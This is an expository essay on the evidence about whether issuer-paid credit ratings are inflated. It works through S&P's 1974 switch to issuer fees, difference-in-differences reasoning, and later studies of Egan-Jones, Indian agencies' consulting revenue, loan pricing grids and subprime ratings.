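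The rise was also uneven. Jiang and colleagues found it only among bonds with a stronger conflict of interest, which they measured by higher expected fees or lower credit quality. An agency has more to lose when a large fee is at stake, and a weak company has more reason to press for a better grade. If S&P had simply become more lenient in 1974, perhaps under a new manager, bonds that brought in small fees should have gained as well. (Researchers have since looked for similar patterns in modern ratings.)

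### The difference-in-differences calculation

The method behind this comparison is called difference-in-differences. As *Inference with a single treated cluster* (2020) explains, the estimate can be as simple as comparing a group's change in average outcome, before and after an event, with the change in groups that the event did not affect. Here the outcome is the average grade:

effect = (S&P after − S&P before) − (Moody's after − Moody's before)

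Splitting each average into parts shows why this works. Q₁ and Q₂ are the average quality of the bonds issued before and after the switch, as both agencies see it. S&P habitually adds or subtracts an amount s, and Moody's an amount m. The effect of the switch on S&P's grades is e.

S&P before = Q₁ + s

S&P after = Q₂ + s + e

Moody's before = Q₁ + m

Moody's after = Q₂ + m

S&P's average rating changes by Q₂ − Q₁ + e, and Moody's by Q₂ − Q₁. Subtracting Moody's change from S&P's leaves e. The quality of the bonds and the two agencies' habits cancel out.

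In the invented averages below, a full letter category counts as one point, with BBB as 5 and A as 6.

| | Before July 1974 | After July 1974 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| S&P | 5.8 | 5.9 | +0.1 |
| Moody's | 6.0 | 5.9 | −0.1 |
| S&P minus Moody's | −0.2 | 0.0 | +0.2 |

effect = (5.9 − 5.8) − (5.9 − 6.0) = 0.1 − (−0.1) = 0.2

S&P's grades rose by 0.1, but that rise shows only half the effect, because the bonds had become riskier and honest grades would have fallen. A researcher who compared the two agencies only after the switch would find no gap and might conclude that issuers' fees make no difference.

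The calculation assumes that without the switch, S&P's average would have moved in step with Moody's. Suppose the bonds in the example had not become riskier, and Moody's average fell by 0.1 because Moody's had become stricter. The true effect of the switch on S&P's average would then be 0.1, but the formula would still give 0.2.

Using the same bond for both agencies makes the assumption more believable than in most studies of this kind, which compare different people or places. But the bonds issued before July 1974 are different from those issued after it. Suppose Moody's rated electric utilities 0.4 higher than S&P did and rated manufacturers the same. If utilities went from half of all new bonds to none, the average gap would shrink from 0.2 to zero even if neither agency changed how it rated bonds. A study can guard against this by comparing earlier and later bonds from the same type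 of issuer, such as utilities.

Which agency was stricter seems to have depended on the kind of borrower. *Sowing the Seeds of a Future Crisis* (2021), a history of how the SEC came to rely on ratings, cites a 1974 report on city and state bonds in which S&P was somewhat more generous than Moody's. Jiang and colleagues found that Moody's was more generous than S&P on corporate bonds.

### Only one agency switched

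S&P switched from investor fees to issuer fees only once, so even a study of hundreds of bonds covers a single switch. Any other change at S&P in 1974, such as a new method or a new committee, would have affected all its ratings together, and adding more bonds to the study wouldn't reveal it.

Statisticians call this the problem of few treated units, and ordinary methods handle it badly. In *Inference with few treated units*, Alvarez, Ferman and Wüthrich (2025) simulated studies with 100 unaffected units, one affected unit and no true effect. A common test should have given false positives 5% of the time, but it gave them 84% of the time. With five affected units, the rate was still 15%.

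Drift in the agencies' strictness could make the effect of the 1974 switch hard to detect, as an invented example shows. Suppose a study has 250 bonds from before July 1974 and 250 from after it, and the gap between the two agencies' ratings varies from bond to bond with a standard deviation of half a category. If the bonds are independent, the standard error of the estimated effect is about 0.045 categories, so an effect of 0.2 would seem to be very strong evidence. But if each agency's general strictness also drifts between periods, with a standard deviation of 0.1, drift alone gives the estimate a standard error of 0.2, as large as the effect, because the estimate combines four averages (two agencies in two periods). If the standard deviation of the drift is only 0.02, the total standard error is about 0.06 and the effect is still convincing.

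The result is therefore reliable only to the extent that the agencies' standards were steady, and there is reason to doubt that they were very steady. *The credit rating industry* (1994), an article from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, reports that ratings rank borrowers accurately by default risk, but that the meaning of a given letter grade varies over time and between agencies.

One remedy is to compare S&P's and Moody's ratings year by year. *Difference-in-differences with as few as two cross-sectional units* (2024) argues that one affected and one unaffected unit can be enough if there are several periods before and after the event. The two must follow parallel trends apart from the event's effect, and the affected one must not react much in advance. If S&P had been 0.2 below Moody's in 1971, 1972 and 1973 and level with it from 1975 onwards, the switch would be the obvious explanation.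 If the gap had narrowed steadily from 0.3 in 1971 to zero in 1975, something else was probably already narrowing it before the switch. S&P may also have rated more leniently in early 1974 to win over companies it was about to charge, in which case the comparison would understate the switch's effect.

The fee pattern that Jiang and colleagues found helps rule out a general drift in S&P's standards, which should have raised its grades for all bonds, whatever fee they brought in. Subtracting the change in the gap for low-fee bonds from the change for high-fee bonds removes any such drift. There seems to have been little, since the low-fee, stronger bonds showed no rise. A rival explanation therefore has to involve a change at S&P in about 1974 that mainly affected the issuers who paid most or were weakest, such as better access to their confidential plans.

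### Moody's had already changed its payer

Moody's had charged issuers since 1970, so issuers paid it throughout the study period. The comparison is still valid if any effect of this on Moody's ratings was complete by 1971. It would understate the effect on S&P if Moody's was still becoming more lenient in the mid-1970s, and overstate it if Moody's became too lenient at first and then tightened.

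Moody's earlier switch provides a further check. If issuers' fees raise either agency's grades by 0.2 and the two agencies otherwise have equal standards, the average gap between their grades should open in 1970 and close in 1974.

| Period | Who pays Moody's | Who pays S&P | Moody's minus S&P if fees add 0.2 | Moody's minus S&P if S&P is simply 0.2 stricter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1970 | investors | investors | 0.0 | 0.2 |
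| 1970 to mid-1974 | issuers | investors | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| After mid-1974 | issuers | issuers | 0.0 | 0.2 |

Jiang and colleagues' bond sample starts in 1971 and covers only the last two rows, which match the fee explanation. Evidence that the gap had opened in 1970 would make coincidence much less likely, because two changes, at different agencies and in opposite directions, would both have to be due to chance.

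Moody's could also change its grades for reasons S&P didn't share. It raised New York City's bonds from Baa-1 to A on 18 December 1972, one day before a state senate committee opened hearings on bond ratings (SEC staff report on the city's finances, 1977). Moody's cited rising property values and a better short-term position, but the SEC's staff found that the city's finances had not improved in significant respects. The corporate study did not include city bonds, and the timing may have been a coincidence. But if politics could influence Moody's grades, those grades were not a fixed benchmark.

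### Other events of 1973 to 1975

The United States was in recession from late 1973 to early 1975. Moody's and S&P rated the same bonds, so the recession affects the estimate only if the agencies responded to it differently. That could easily have happened with weaker companies, which recessions hurt most. If Moody's lowered their ratings sooner than S&P did, the gap between the agencies would have closed for weak bonds and stayed the same for strong ones. Jiang and colleagues attribute both this pattern and a link with fees to conflicts of interest. The link with fees is harder to explain by the recession.

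Meanwhile, the SEC was writing ratings into its rules for securities firms. A firm had to hold enough capital after subtracting a "haircut", a percentage of the value of each security it owned, and the new rule based the haircut on the security's rating. The SEC proposed the rule in November 1973 and adopted it in June 1975 (Moreau 2007, *Regulatory versus Informational Value of Bond Ratings*). A March 1976 letter confirmed that the rule covered ratings from Moody's, S&P and Fitch (*Sowing the Seeds of a Future Crisis*).

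Since the rule treated Moody's and S&P alike, it shouldn't have closed the gap between them by itself. But it may have amplified the effect of S&P's switch by giving issuers more reason to want high grades just when S&P had begun to depend on their fees. Looking only at bonds issued between July 1974 and June 1975 would avoid most of this problem, but much of that year fell in the recession, and firms had known about the proposed rule since 1973.

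Moreau also found that ratings explained more of the variation in bond yields once the rule was in force, which he treats as a sign of regulatory influence. His samples come from the ends of 1971, 1973 and 1975. S&P also switched from investor fees to issuer fees between the 1973 and 1975 samples, so ratings may have explained more of the variation because they had become more informative.

The change to S&P's scale looks like the most serious coincidence. S&P added plus and minus signs to its letters in 1974, the year it began charging companies. Moody's did nothing similar for corporate bonds until 1982, when it added numbers to its letters. A difference-in-differences calculation does not remove the effect of a change in only one agency's scale.

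How much the plus and minus signs distort the comparison depends on how a study counts them. If each sign is worth a third of a category, a company that S&P would once have rated BBB, but which was close to an A, now gets BBB+ and gains a third of a point. A company that only just deserved its A now gets A- and loses a third. These changes largely offset each other unless one sign is much more common. To raise the average rating by 0.2 without any change in S&P's opinions, the share of bonds with a plus would have to exceed the share with a minus by 60 percentage points, for example 70% against 10%, which is hard to believe.

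If a study ignores the plus and minus signs and counts BBB+ as BBB, the new scale doesn't automatically change its results. The scale could still have influenced S&P's analysts, who might have hesitated to give a borderline company an A but been willing to give it an A-. That would have to happen to about one bond in five to explain the whole rise, so the new signs could account for some of the increase but probably not all of it. It also isn't obvious why they would favour issuers who paid more.

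### Who still wanted a rating from S&P

Once companies were paying S&P, they had some say in whether it rated them, so selection alone could have raised its average grade.

Rating shopping alone could produce the rise of 0.2 of a category that Jiang and colleagues found. Suppose Moody's rates ten bonds A, and S&P rates eight of them A and two BBB, so S&P's average is 0.2 of a category lower. After July 1974, the two companies that expect a BBB from S&P decide not to pay for it. S&P now rates only the eight bonds on which it agrees with Moody's, and the gap disappears. This rise would also show up mainly among weaker companies.

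A company could do this only if it could sell bonds without a rating from S&P. Cities and states often did. *Sowing the Seeds of a Future Crisis* cites figures showing that, around 1970, both agencies rated 60% of city and state bonds by dollar volume, and Moody's alone rated another 35%. Companies may have had less freedom to skip a rating. Shopping would reduce the share of new bonds carrying both ratings after the switch. In the example, the number falls from ten to eight. If the real share held steady, shopping can't be the main explanation.

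### Bonsall's case for better information

Bonsall (2014) interprets the switch more favorably in *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties*, arguing that a contract between an agency and a company should improve the flow of confidential information. An issuer-paid agency might then give higher grades because it knows more. Bonsall used a difference-in-differences design covering the adoption of issuer fees by both Moody's and S&P.

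Studying both agencies' switches to issuer fees helps rule out other events that coincided with either one. S&P's new plus and minus signs, for instance, can't explain a change at Moody's four years earlier. Moody's switch in 1970 coincided with the bankruptcy of the railroad Penn Central, which followed a long period in which few large American companies had defaulted. The shock may have pushed agencies to work harder regardless of who was paying them. But it should have affected both agencies, and a difference-in-differences design removes effects they shared.

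Bonsall found that when issuer-paid agencies gave more optimistic ratings, the companies went on to earn higher profits. For example, S&P, still paid by investors, might rate two paper companies BBB in 1972, while Moody's rates the first A and the second Baa, its equivalent of BBB. If Moody's has learned in confidence that the first company is about to win a large contract, that company should earn more over the next few years, but if Moody's is only pleasing a good customer, there is no reason to expect a difference. A better rating also raises profit by lowering a company's interest bill, but Jiang and colleagues estimated the saving at only a tenth of a percent of the amount borrowed.

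This is good evidence that the higher ratings contained information. It doesn't rule out inflation, because adding a fifth of a category to every client's grade would leave the difference between the two paper companies unchanged.

Bonsall also studied bond trading. A dealer buys a bond at one price and sells it at a slightly higher one, and the difference is called the bid-ask spread. Dealers widen it when they fear that the person they are trading with knows something they don't. Bonsall found that differences between issuer-paid and investor-paid ratings were associated with narrower spreads, although disagreement might be expected to widen them by suggesting doubt about the bond. Narrower spreads would be expected if the issuer-paid rating was making private information public. Spreads also depend on how often a bond trades, so this evidence is less direct than the evidence on profits.

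He also found that after an agency began charging issuers, its ratings predicted default more accurately and earlier, relative to those of an investor-paid agency. The improvement in timing is surprising because Egan-Jones, which charges investors, has usually been quicker than its issuer-paid rivals in recent decades. This suggests that Egan-Jones's speed is due more to other characteristics of the firm than to its being paid by investors. The gain in accuracy, like the link with profits, could occur even if all the ratings were somewhat too high.

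Issuers' fees may also have improved ratings by paying for more people to produce them. Moody's never employed more than four people between 1920 and 1935. The report on city and state bonds that *Sowing the Seeds of a Future Crisis* cites attributes the hiring of many professional analysts partly to the new fees. By 1995, S&P had 800 analysts and Moody's had 560. Most of that growth came long after the 1970s, so it is weak evidence about S&P's grades in 1975.

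Bonsall has continued to defend the issuer-paid model. In an article from Penn State, his university, he calls a later study he wrote with several colleagues a "counterpunch" to research critical of the model. He also says that agencies behave responsibly because they have a reputation to maintain.

### Pressure, information or both

Bonsall presents his results as a reinterpretation of Jiang and colleagues' findings, but the two studies mostly measure different things, and each explanation fits some of the evidence poorly.

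| Finding | If fees brought pressure | If fees brought information |
|---|---|---|
| S&P's grades rose to match Moody's | Both agencies now had issuers to please | Both agencies now had confidential access |
| The rise appeared where expected fees were higher | S&P had more to lose | Explained only if these issuers also disclosed more |
| The rise appeared where credit was weaker | These issuers gained most from a better grade | Public facts left the most doubt about these issuers |
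| Higher issuer-paid grades preceded higher profits | Not explained | The confidential good news was true |
| Disagreement went with narrower spreads | Not explained | Dealers learned from the issuer-paid rating |
| Default prediction improved | Not explained | Analysts had more to go on |

Better information can explain the rise in grades only if knowing more would raise them on average. This can happen without bias because notches are unequal steps in risk. The effect is larger for weaker companies, whose risk of default varies more, so it fits the finding about credit quality. But a rise of more than half a notch would require a great deal of private information, and simple public measures already explain most differences between ratings. Companies may also have volunteered good news and kept quiet about bad news. A careful agency would have allowed for that, but S&P was new to the arrangement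 and may not have.

The link with fees is the strongest evidence for pressure, though it isn't conclusive. If the companies that paid the most were large and complicated, their managers had more to explain, and a big fee may have bought more of the analysts' time. Higher fees could then have given S&P both a stronger incentive to inflate ratings and better information about the companies.

Both explanations could be true. Jiang and colleagues would have found the same rise of 0.2 if information had contributed 0.15 and pressure 0.05, or the reverse. Bonsall's results make it unlikely that information contributed nothing, but they put no upper limit on the contribution of pressure. A rise due to information makes a rating more useful to investors, while a rise due to pressure makes it misleading.

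Tracking the high-fee bonds after they were issued would help show whether S&P had good reasons to raise their grades. If it did, then among bonds that S&P rated A after July 1974, those from high-fee issuers should have performed as well as the others. If the high-fee issuers later earned lower profits or were downgraded more often than other A-rated issuers, S&P had probably rated them too highly. Low profits and downgrades are far more common than defaults, so this test wouldn't need an impossibly large sample.

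Most likely, issuers' fees gave S&P better information and also made it somewhat more lenient. The fee pattern would be a strange coincidence if there had been no pressure, as would the link between higher ratings and later profits if those ratings had been only favours.

### The Kroll and Morningstar switches

Two later changes in who pays for ratings, at Kroll Bond Rating Agency and Morningstar Credit Ratings, could supply evidence that a single switch cannot. These agencies succeeded LACE Financial and Realpoint, which were paid by subscribers. *SEC report on credit rating agencies*, a 2011 blog post, notes that seven of the ten agencies registered with the SEC already relied mainly on issuers' fees, and that the newcomers were mainly interested in issuers of asset-backed securities, which are bonds that pay investors out of a pool of loans or other assets.

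Kroll and Morningstar started with bonds backed by commercial mortgages. Only a few banks arranged such deals, so a new agency could easily end up depending on one of them. An SEC rule bars a registered agency from issuing ratings for a client that supplied 10% or more of the agency's net revenue in the previous year. The SEC temporarily exempted Kroll in September 2011 and Morningstar in March 2012, and extended each exemption twice.

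This setting is in some ways better than 1974. The agencies published their ratings, and several agencies usually rated each deal, especially its safest portions, so a researcher could compare ratings of the same security, as Jiang and colleagues did. The pressure should also have been easier to detect, because a new agency could lose a tenth of its income if it lost one arranger.

A before-and-after comparison is difficult for Kroll because it was entering the market for these securities and had few earlier ratings of the same kind to compare with its later ones. Morningstar is a more promising case because it was expanding in a market where it already worked. But both agencies changed owners just before they changed who paid them, and new owners may bring new managers, methods and ambitions. Their predecessors, LACE and Realpoint, also had some influential clients, since each had needed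 an exemption from the same 10% rule when it registered in 2008.

Rating shopping could also have raised Morningstar's published grades after the switch, even with unchanged standards, if arrangers went elsewhere whenever its preliminary opinion was too low. To separate this effect from inflation, a researcher would need either the preliminary opinions that arrangers turned down or a set of deals that Morningstar rated whether or not anyone hired it.

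## Whether ratings are higher where the issuer's money matters more

An agency may change who pays it only once in its history, but its clients always differ in how much money they bring in. If fees raise ratings, they should raise them most for the clients that bring in the most money and for those that gain most from a better grade. A fixed difference in rating scale should be the same for every client. S&P's ratings after 1974 fit the fee explanation, because they rose only for high-fee and weaker bonds. Later researchers have built studies around this idea.

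The idea assumes that generous ratings earn agencies more money, and they seem to. In 2010, Moody's and Fitch recalibrated their scales for American cities and states, which raised ratings even though the borrowers were no safer. Beatty, Gillette and colleagues (2019) found in *Do Rating Agencies Benefit from Providing Higher Ratings?* that the change also brought the agencies larger fees.

### Adding the client's importance to the comparison

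Researchers test for extra leniency with a regression, which fits one formula to many ratings. In the formula, R is the grade, in notches, that agency j gives company i. P is 1 for an issuer-paid agency and 0 for an investor-paid one. M measures how much the company's money matters. In the simplest case, M is 1 for a company that often issues bonds and 0 for one that rarely does.

Rᵢⱼ = α + βPⱼ + γMᵢ + δ(Pⱼ × Mᵢ) + controls + error

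The product P × M is the interaction term. It equals 1 only when an issuer-paid agency rates a frequent issuer, so its coefficient δ measures how much more generous that agency is to frequent issuers than to rare ones, compared with the investor-paid agency. Here are some invented average grades:

| | Rare issuers | Frequent issuers |
|---|---|---|
| Investor-paid agency | 12.0 | 14.0 |
| Issuer-paid agency | 11.7 | 14.1 |
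| Gap | −0.3 | +0.1 |

Both agencies rate frequent issuers higher, probably because they tend to be large and safe, and γ (here 2.0) accounts for this. The issuer-paid agency rates rare issuers 0.3 notches lower than the investor-paid agency does, which is β. Its ratings relative to the investor-paid agency's are 0.4 notches higher for frequent issuers than for rare ones, which is δ.

With equal numbers of each kind of company, the issuer-paid agency in the example is stricter on average, just as Qin and Zhou found S&P to be stricter than Egan-Jones. The interaction term still captures the issuer-paid agency's extra leniency toward frequent issuers.

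Like the accuracy ratio, the interaction coefficient, δ, doesn't measure inflation that all clients receive equally. If the issuer-paid agency added half a notch to every client's grade, β would rise by half a notch and δ wouldn't change.

### Strobl and Xia's three warning signs

*The Issuer-Pays Rating Model and Ratings Inflation*, a 2012 paper by Strobl and Xia, compared S&P's ratings with Egan-Jones's. It found that S&P was more likely to give the higher grade when an issuer had more short-term debt, a newly appointed chief executive or finance chief, or a history of issuing bonds without an S&P rating. Egan-Jones lists the paper on *Federal Reserve & Academic Studies*, its web page of research favorable to the agency.

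Each trait plausibly gives S&P a reason to rate the company generously. A company with a lot of short-term debt will soon need ratings to borrow again. New managers may reconsider which agencies the company hires. A company that has often gone without an S&P rating can do so again.

Timing could also explain the new-manager result. Boards often replace executives when a company is in trouble, and Egan-Jones tends to cut ratings sooner than S&P, so S&P's rating would be higher for a few months regardless of who paid for it. The short-term debt result is also ambiguous, because such debt makes a company vulnerable to a sudden loss of funding, and the two agencies may disagree about how much that matters. The result for companies with a history of skipping S&P is harder to explain in these ways, because that history reflects a company's relationship with S&P more than its finances.

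Strobl and Xia found no link between these traits and bond yields, and suggest that investors may not know about S&P's incentive. If investors had known, they should have demanded more interest from these companies than from others with the same rating. But investors would also have demanded nothing extra if the ratings were accurate, so this result doesn't help show that the ratings were inflated.

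### Companies that S&P rates above Egan-Jones

Badoer and colleagues made the most thorough attempt to show that a gap between S&P's and Egan-Jones's ratings reflects more than a difference of opinion. They call a company overrated if S&P rates it higher than Egan-Jones does and underrated if S&P rates it lower, and they test these labels in five ways.

Badoer and colleagues first compared companies with the same S&P rating. Those that Egan-Jones rated lower had weaker finances and later defaulted more often than the rest. Those it rated higher defaulted about as often as companies on which the agencies agreed. Egan-Jones's rating thus added information to S&P's only when it was lower. Badoer and colleagues consider this asymmetry hard to explain without a conflict of interest, because honest mistakes should occur in both directions.

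The asymmetry is weaker evidence than it looks, because one notch doesn't represent the same difference in default risk everywhere on the scale. Suppose S&P rates a group of companies BBB- and Egan-Jones is always right. At S&P's long-run default rates, 0.44% of those that Egan-Jones rates BB+ would default in a year, against 0.22% of those it rates BBB- and 0.19% of those it rates BBB. Compared with the companies on which the agencies agree, the overrated group's default rate would be 0.22 percentage points higher and the underrated group's only 0.03 points lower, a difference no realistic sample could detect. For companies that S&P rates BB, the two differences would be 0.46 and 0.20 points. Honest disagreement would therefore produce an asymmetry too, at least over much of the scale.

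The higher default rate among overrated companies is useful evidence even without the asymmetry. Weak accounts alone would prove little, since S&P might have had favorable private information that outweighed them. If it had, these companies shouldn't have defaulted more often than others with the same S&P grade.

S&P was more likely to overrate companies that brought it more revenue, namely frequent issuers and those with many bonds outstanding. It was also more likely to overrate companies with stronger reasons to shop for ratings, such as those rated junk or at the boundary between junk and investment grade.

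The boundary result is weaker evidence about issuers' fees than the revenue result. Investors who own a bond rated BBB- often want it to stay there, so a lenient rating from S&P could please them as much as the issuer. Egan-Jones may not be neutral near the boundary either. *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (Fazeli, 2020) found that it gave better grades to higher-yielding bonds, especially near the boundary. But those better grades should have narrowed the gap with S&P, so they can't explain why S&P's rating was more often the higher of the two.

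Badoer and colleagues also followed both agencies' ratings after Egan-Jones began covering a company. S&P was more likely to move toward Egan-Jones's rating, and moved faster, when it had started out more optimistic than when it had started out more pessimistic. Egan-Jones showed no such pattern. If the gap had come from a permanent difference in the agencies' scales, it would have persisted. They conclude that S&P's optimistic ratings were less timely than Egan-Jones's. That makes them poorer ratings but not necessarily favors to issuers, since an agency protecting a client might be expected to keep a generous rating for as long as it could.

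### When a company loses an outside analyst

Frequent issuers differ from rare ones in many ways besides what they pay, so Badoer and colleagues also studied mergers and closures of brokerage firms, which changed S&P's incentives for reasons unrelated to the companies themselves.

When two brokers merge and each employs an analyst who forecasts the same company's earnings, the merged firm usually needs only one. The company then loses an analyst for reasons unrelated to its own prospects. According to earlier research by Fong and colleagues, forecasts are on average less optimistic and more accurate when more analysts follow a company. More analysts therefore make a flattering credit rating harder to defend, and losing one gives S&P more room to inflate the rating without anyone noticing.

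The researchers compared companies that lost an analyst with companies that had the same S&P and Egan-Jones ratings but didn't lose one. After the mergers and closures, S&P became much more likely to overrate the companies that lost an analyst. To use invented numbers, if the overrated share rose from 20% to 30% among those companies and from 20% to 22% among the others, the effect would be 8 percentage points.

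This is the best of the five tests, because a brokerage merger can't change a fixed difference in scale or a company's habit of issuing bonds. But the test counts S&P as overrating a company when its rating is above Egan-Jones's, and that gap can also open because Egan-Jones has lowered its rating. Egan-Jones depends on public information, so the loss of an analyst covering a company probably hurts it more than S&P, which can ask the company's managers. An agency that knows less tends to give lower ratings on average, even if it is unbiased. Checking whether S&P's own ratings rose, or failed to fall when they should have, would distinguish the two explanations.

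Badoer and colleagues then used their measure to study how lenders respond. Bond investors charged companies more when S&P was the more positive agency. Some companies with favorable S&P ratings then borrowed from banks and other well-informed lenders instead of issuing bonds. If investors distrust high grades in general, a sound company that deserves its high grade pays more to issue bonds, and it can avoid this by borrowing from a lender that will examine its business directly. These results seem to be in tension with Strobl and Xia's, although investors could notice that two agencies disagree without knowing which traits make S&P lenient.

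James, one of the three researchers, disclosed past work as a paid expert for S&P in lawsuits over its ratings of complex securities. Any resulting bias would presumably have made the findings more favorable to S&P.

### Clients that also bought consulting in India

American rating agencies keep secret what each client pays them, so researchers have to guess a client's importance from the number of bonds it issues. Much of that guesswork ended in India in May 2010, when the securities regulator ordered agencies to disclose what share of each issuer's payments was for services other than ratings.

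These services include risk management, industry analysis and management consulting. At CRISIL, India's largest rating agency and a subsidiary of S&P's parent company, ratings brought in only 36% of revenue in 2013. An agency could easily earn more from advising a company than from rating it.

Baghai and Becker (2015), in *Non-rating revenue and conflicts of interest*, compared the grades that different agencies gave the same issuer in the same year. A simple version of their regression is:

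Rᵢⱼₜ = θᵢₜ + δNᵢⱼₜ + error

N is 1 if agency j earned non-rating revenue from issuer i in year t. θ is a separate constant for each issuer in each year. It absorbs whatever all the agencies could see, such as a bad harvest or rising debt, which leaves only the disagreement between agencies to be explained.

An agency that earned non-rating revenue from an issuer rated it 0.3 notches higher on average than other agencies did, equivalent to a full notch for three issuers in ten. The difference grew with the amount paid, which is evidence against the explanation that agencies selling consulting were simply more lenient. Total fees were also associated with higher ratings, but less strongly than non-rating fees. Baghai and Becker suggest that an agency and its client can adjust the size of a consulting contract more easily than a rating fee, and that consulting may be more profitable.

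All five agencies in the study charge issuers, so this comparison doesn't depend on an investor-paid agency being neutral. It shows what happens when some issuer-paid agencies have more money at stake than others, but not how an investor-paid agency would have rated these companies.

Baghai and Becker found that, among companies with the same rating, those that bought non-rating services were more likely to default in the following year. There should have been no difference if their higher grades had been justified, whether because consulting taught the agency something good about the client or because it made the client safer.

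A harder objection is that high ratings may have attracted the consulting business. Two honest agencies might rate a company, one a notch too high and the other a notch too low, and the company might then buy consulting from the agency that rated it higher. Consulting clients would then have higher ratings and default more often than other companies with the same rating, because their ratings were mistakenly high. The default test can't distinguish this from inflation. Baghai and Becker found that the association between fees and ratings held with a one-year lag, but a mistaken rating can easily last longer than a year. Comparing the same agency's ratings of the same company before and after the consulting began would be more convincing.

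### Loans that cost more after a downgrade

*Who Prices Credit Rating Inflation?* (Herpfer and Maturana, 2025) measures what a company would lose from its next downgrade, while holding the company and the rating agency fixed. It studies loans whose interest rate depends on the borrower's credit rating. A table in the loan contract, called a pricing grid, sets the rate for each grade.

Disney's $2.25 billion credit line from 2005 shows how uneven a grid can be. Disney paid 13 basis points (0.13 percentage points) above a benchmark interest rate if S&P rated it A+ or A, and 14 if S&P rated it A-. A downgrade from A+ to A would cost Disney nothing, but a downgrade from A to A- would cost it up to $225,000 a year. An agency that looks only at credit risk has no reason to treat the two downgrades differently.

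The study covers 1,988 loans to 510 companies, made between 2000 and 2016, with ratings from S&P or Moody's. Its basic regression asks whether a company is less likely to suffer a downgrade in quarters when one would cost it more:

Dᵢₜ = βCᵢₗₜ + controls + error

D is 1 if the agency downgrades company i in quarter t. C is the extra interest on loan l after a one-notch downgrade. The controls include the company's current rating, size, debt and profits. They also include a constant for each company, so the comparison is mainly between periods when the same company had more to lose from a downgrade and periods when it had less.

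In a normal quarter, the agencies downgraded about 26 in 1,000 borrowers. When the cost of a downgrade was one standard deviation higher, or about 12 basis points, they downgraded about 19 in 1,000 and took about 155 days longer to do it. The effect roughly doubled when the regression used a constant for each loan instead of each company.

These effects are large relative to the usual frequency of downgrades but small when measured in notches. About seven missing downgrades a quarter add up to 27 in a year. If each was worth one notch, the average rating of the 1,000 borrowers would end the year less than 0.03 notches too high, a tenth of the difference in India. The two figures are compatible, since a slightly higher interest bill is a much smaller inducement than a consulting contract. But the loan study is better evidence that agencies respond to their clients' interests than that ratings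 in general are badly inflated.

Several further results point to the client's interests as the reason. If S&P and Moody's both rate a borrower, the better rating usually sets the interest rate, so a downgrade by the stricter agency costs the client nothing. Herpfer and Maturana found the reluctance to downgrade mostly where the agency's own rating was the one that counted. Other loans have grids that depend on financial ratios instead of ratings, and there a steep grid made no difference. The effect was also stronger for clients that had borrowed more in the previous four years and for junk-rated clients, who bring agencies more revenue per rating. (The result for past borrowing was no longer statistically significant with a constant for each loan.)

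A company with more to lose might also hide bad news more carefully. To check this, the researchers looked at the 2014–2015 collapse in commodity prices, when everyone could see that oil and mining companies were in trouble. If concealment explained the pattern, it should have weakened among those companies. Instead, it became much stronger, and the agencies concentrated their downgrades on the borrowers with least to lose. The sample contains only 16 downgrades of such companies during the slump, so the exact size of this effect is uncertain.

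Unlike Badoer and colleagues, Herpfer and Maturana found no special effect at the investment-grade boundary. Lenders' incentives may explain the difference. A downgrade to junk hurts both the issuer and the investor in an ordinary bond, but with these loans it brings the lender more interest, so the lender has less reason to want it delayed. If this explanation is right, some of the leniency toward bonds at the boundary probably comes from investors wanting to avoid downgrades, and abolishing issuers' fees wouldn't change that.

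The banks that made the loans seem to have known about the problem. When the grid was one standard deviation steeper, they charged extra interest equal to about 6% of the average margin, and they were quicker to sell those loans. The extra yield shrank within a year after the loan was made, which suggests that later buyers were less aware of the problem. Herpfer and Maturana also found no improvement after S&P and Moody's settled with the US government over their conduct before the financial crisis.

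### Innocent reasons for ratings to follow revenue

Large clients may tell an agency more. A company that issues bonds every few months talks to S&P's analysts all year, and what they learn may justify a higher rating. An agency may also treat size as a greater strength than its rivals do. Since big companies pay more in fees, its ratings would rise with the fees it receives even if its analysts never thought about them.

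*Is there a relationship benefit in credit ratings* (2011), a study of how ratings change as an agency and a company get to know each other, suggests that companies may also learn to use the rating process to their advantage, by presenting themselves better and appealing ratings that disappoint them. Companies don't appeal ratings that are too high, so appeals only push ratings up. According to the paper, this explanation is about as plausible as agencies catering to their best clients, and there is no easy way to tell which is right.

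Issuers might also deceive the agency. *Credit Ratings* (Cohn, Rajan and Strobl, 2016) models an issuer that can manipulate what the agency sees. When the agency checks more closely, a high grade becomes harder to get but also more valuable, because investors trust it more. Under some conditions, the issuer responds by manipulating more. Even a careful agency could then give inflated-looking grades to the companies that most wanted them.

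These explanations make different predictions about the evidence:

| Explanation | Higher grades for important clients | More defaults than others with the same grade | Fewer downgrades when the same client would lose more |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agency wants to please | yes | yes | yes |
| Important clients share more true information | yes | no | no |
| The agency gives too much credit for size | yes | yes | no |
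| Clients take business to the agency that rates them best | yes | yes | no |
| Clients mislead the agency | yes | yes | yes, unless the bad news is public |

The studies of S&P and of India support a "yes" in the first two columns, which is enough to reject better information as the full explanation. The loan study supports a "yes" in the third, and deception is an unlikely reason for it given the commodity slump. No single study covers the whole table, and the loans come from a different market than the Indian ratings. Still, if raters had no wish to please paying clients, it would take several separate coincidences to produce all of these results.

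Issuers' practice at appealing their ratings is the explanation that holds up best. A company facing a costly downgrade will argue harder against it, even when the bad news is public, and its arguments may sway an analyst who never thinks about fees. Investors get the same inflated rating whether the cause is fees or appeals, but the remedy differs, because a company could argue just as hard with an investor-paid agency if that agency met with its managers.

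### Subprime ratings when there were no fees to win

Ratings seem to follow revenue most clearly in structured finance, which turns pools of loans into bonds. Fortune's *Report accuses Moody's of ratings bias* (2011) describes research which found that Moody's rated structured products, even simple ones, more generously than corporate bonds. Structured products also earned Moody's more revenue than corporate bonds, which earned it more than government bonds. But this comparison covers only a few kinds of bond, and a different team with different methods rates each kind, so revenue may not explain the difference. Efing and Hau compared issuers of structured products with one another and found that those that gave an agency more business got better ratings from it. This advantage was largest just before the subprime crisis and for products with the worst collateral.

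In *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings*, Lucas (2023) looks at the same market after it collapsed and draws a different conclusion. If S&P inflated its ratings to win fees, it should have stopped when there were no fees left. Issuance of new subprime mortgage bonds fell from $509 billion in 2006 to $27 billion in the second half of 2007, and then to almost nothing. Lucas argues that S&P then had nothing to gain from inflating ratings and had a damaged reputation to repair.

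Its ratings nevertheless stayed too high. In July 2008, analysts at the bank UBS identified 257 subprime bonds that they expected to lose all their principal, and all 257 eventually did. That July, S&P still rated 39 of them investment grade and gave only 36 the CC rating that Lucas considers right for a bond certain to default. Market prices had implied heavy losses for a year, so the information was already available.

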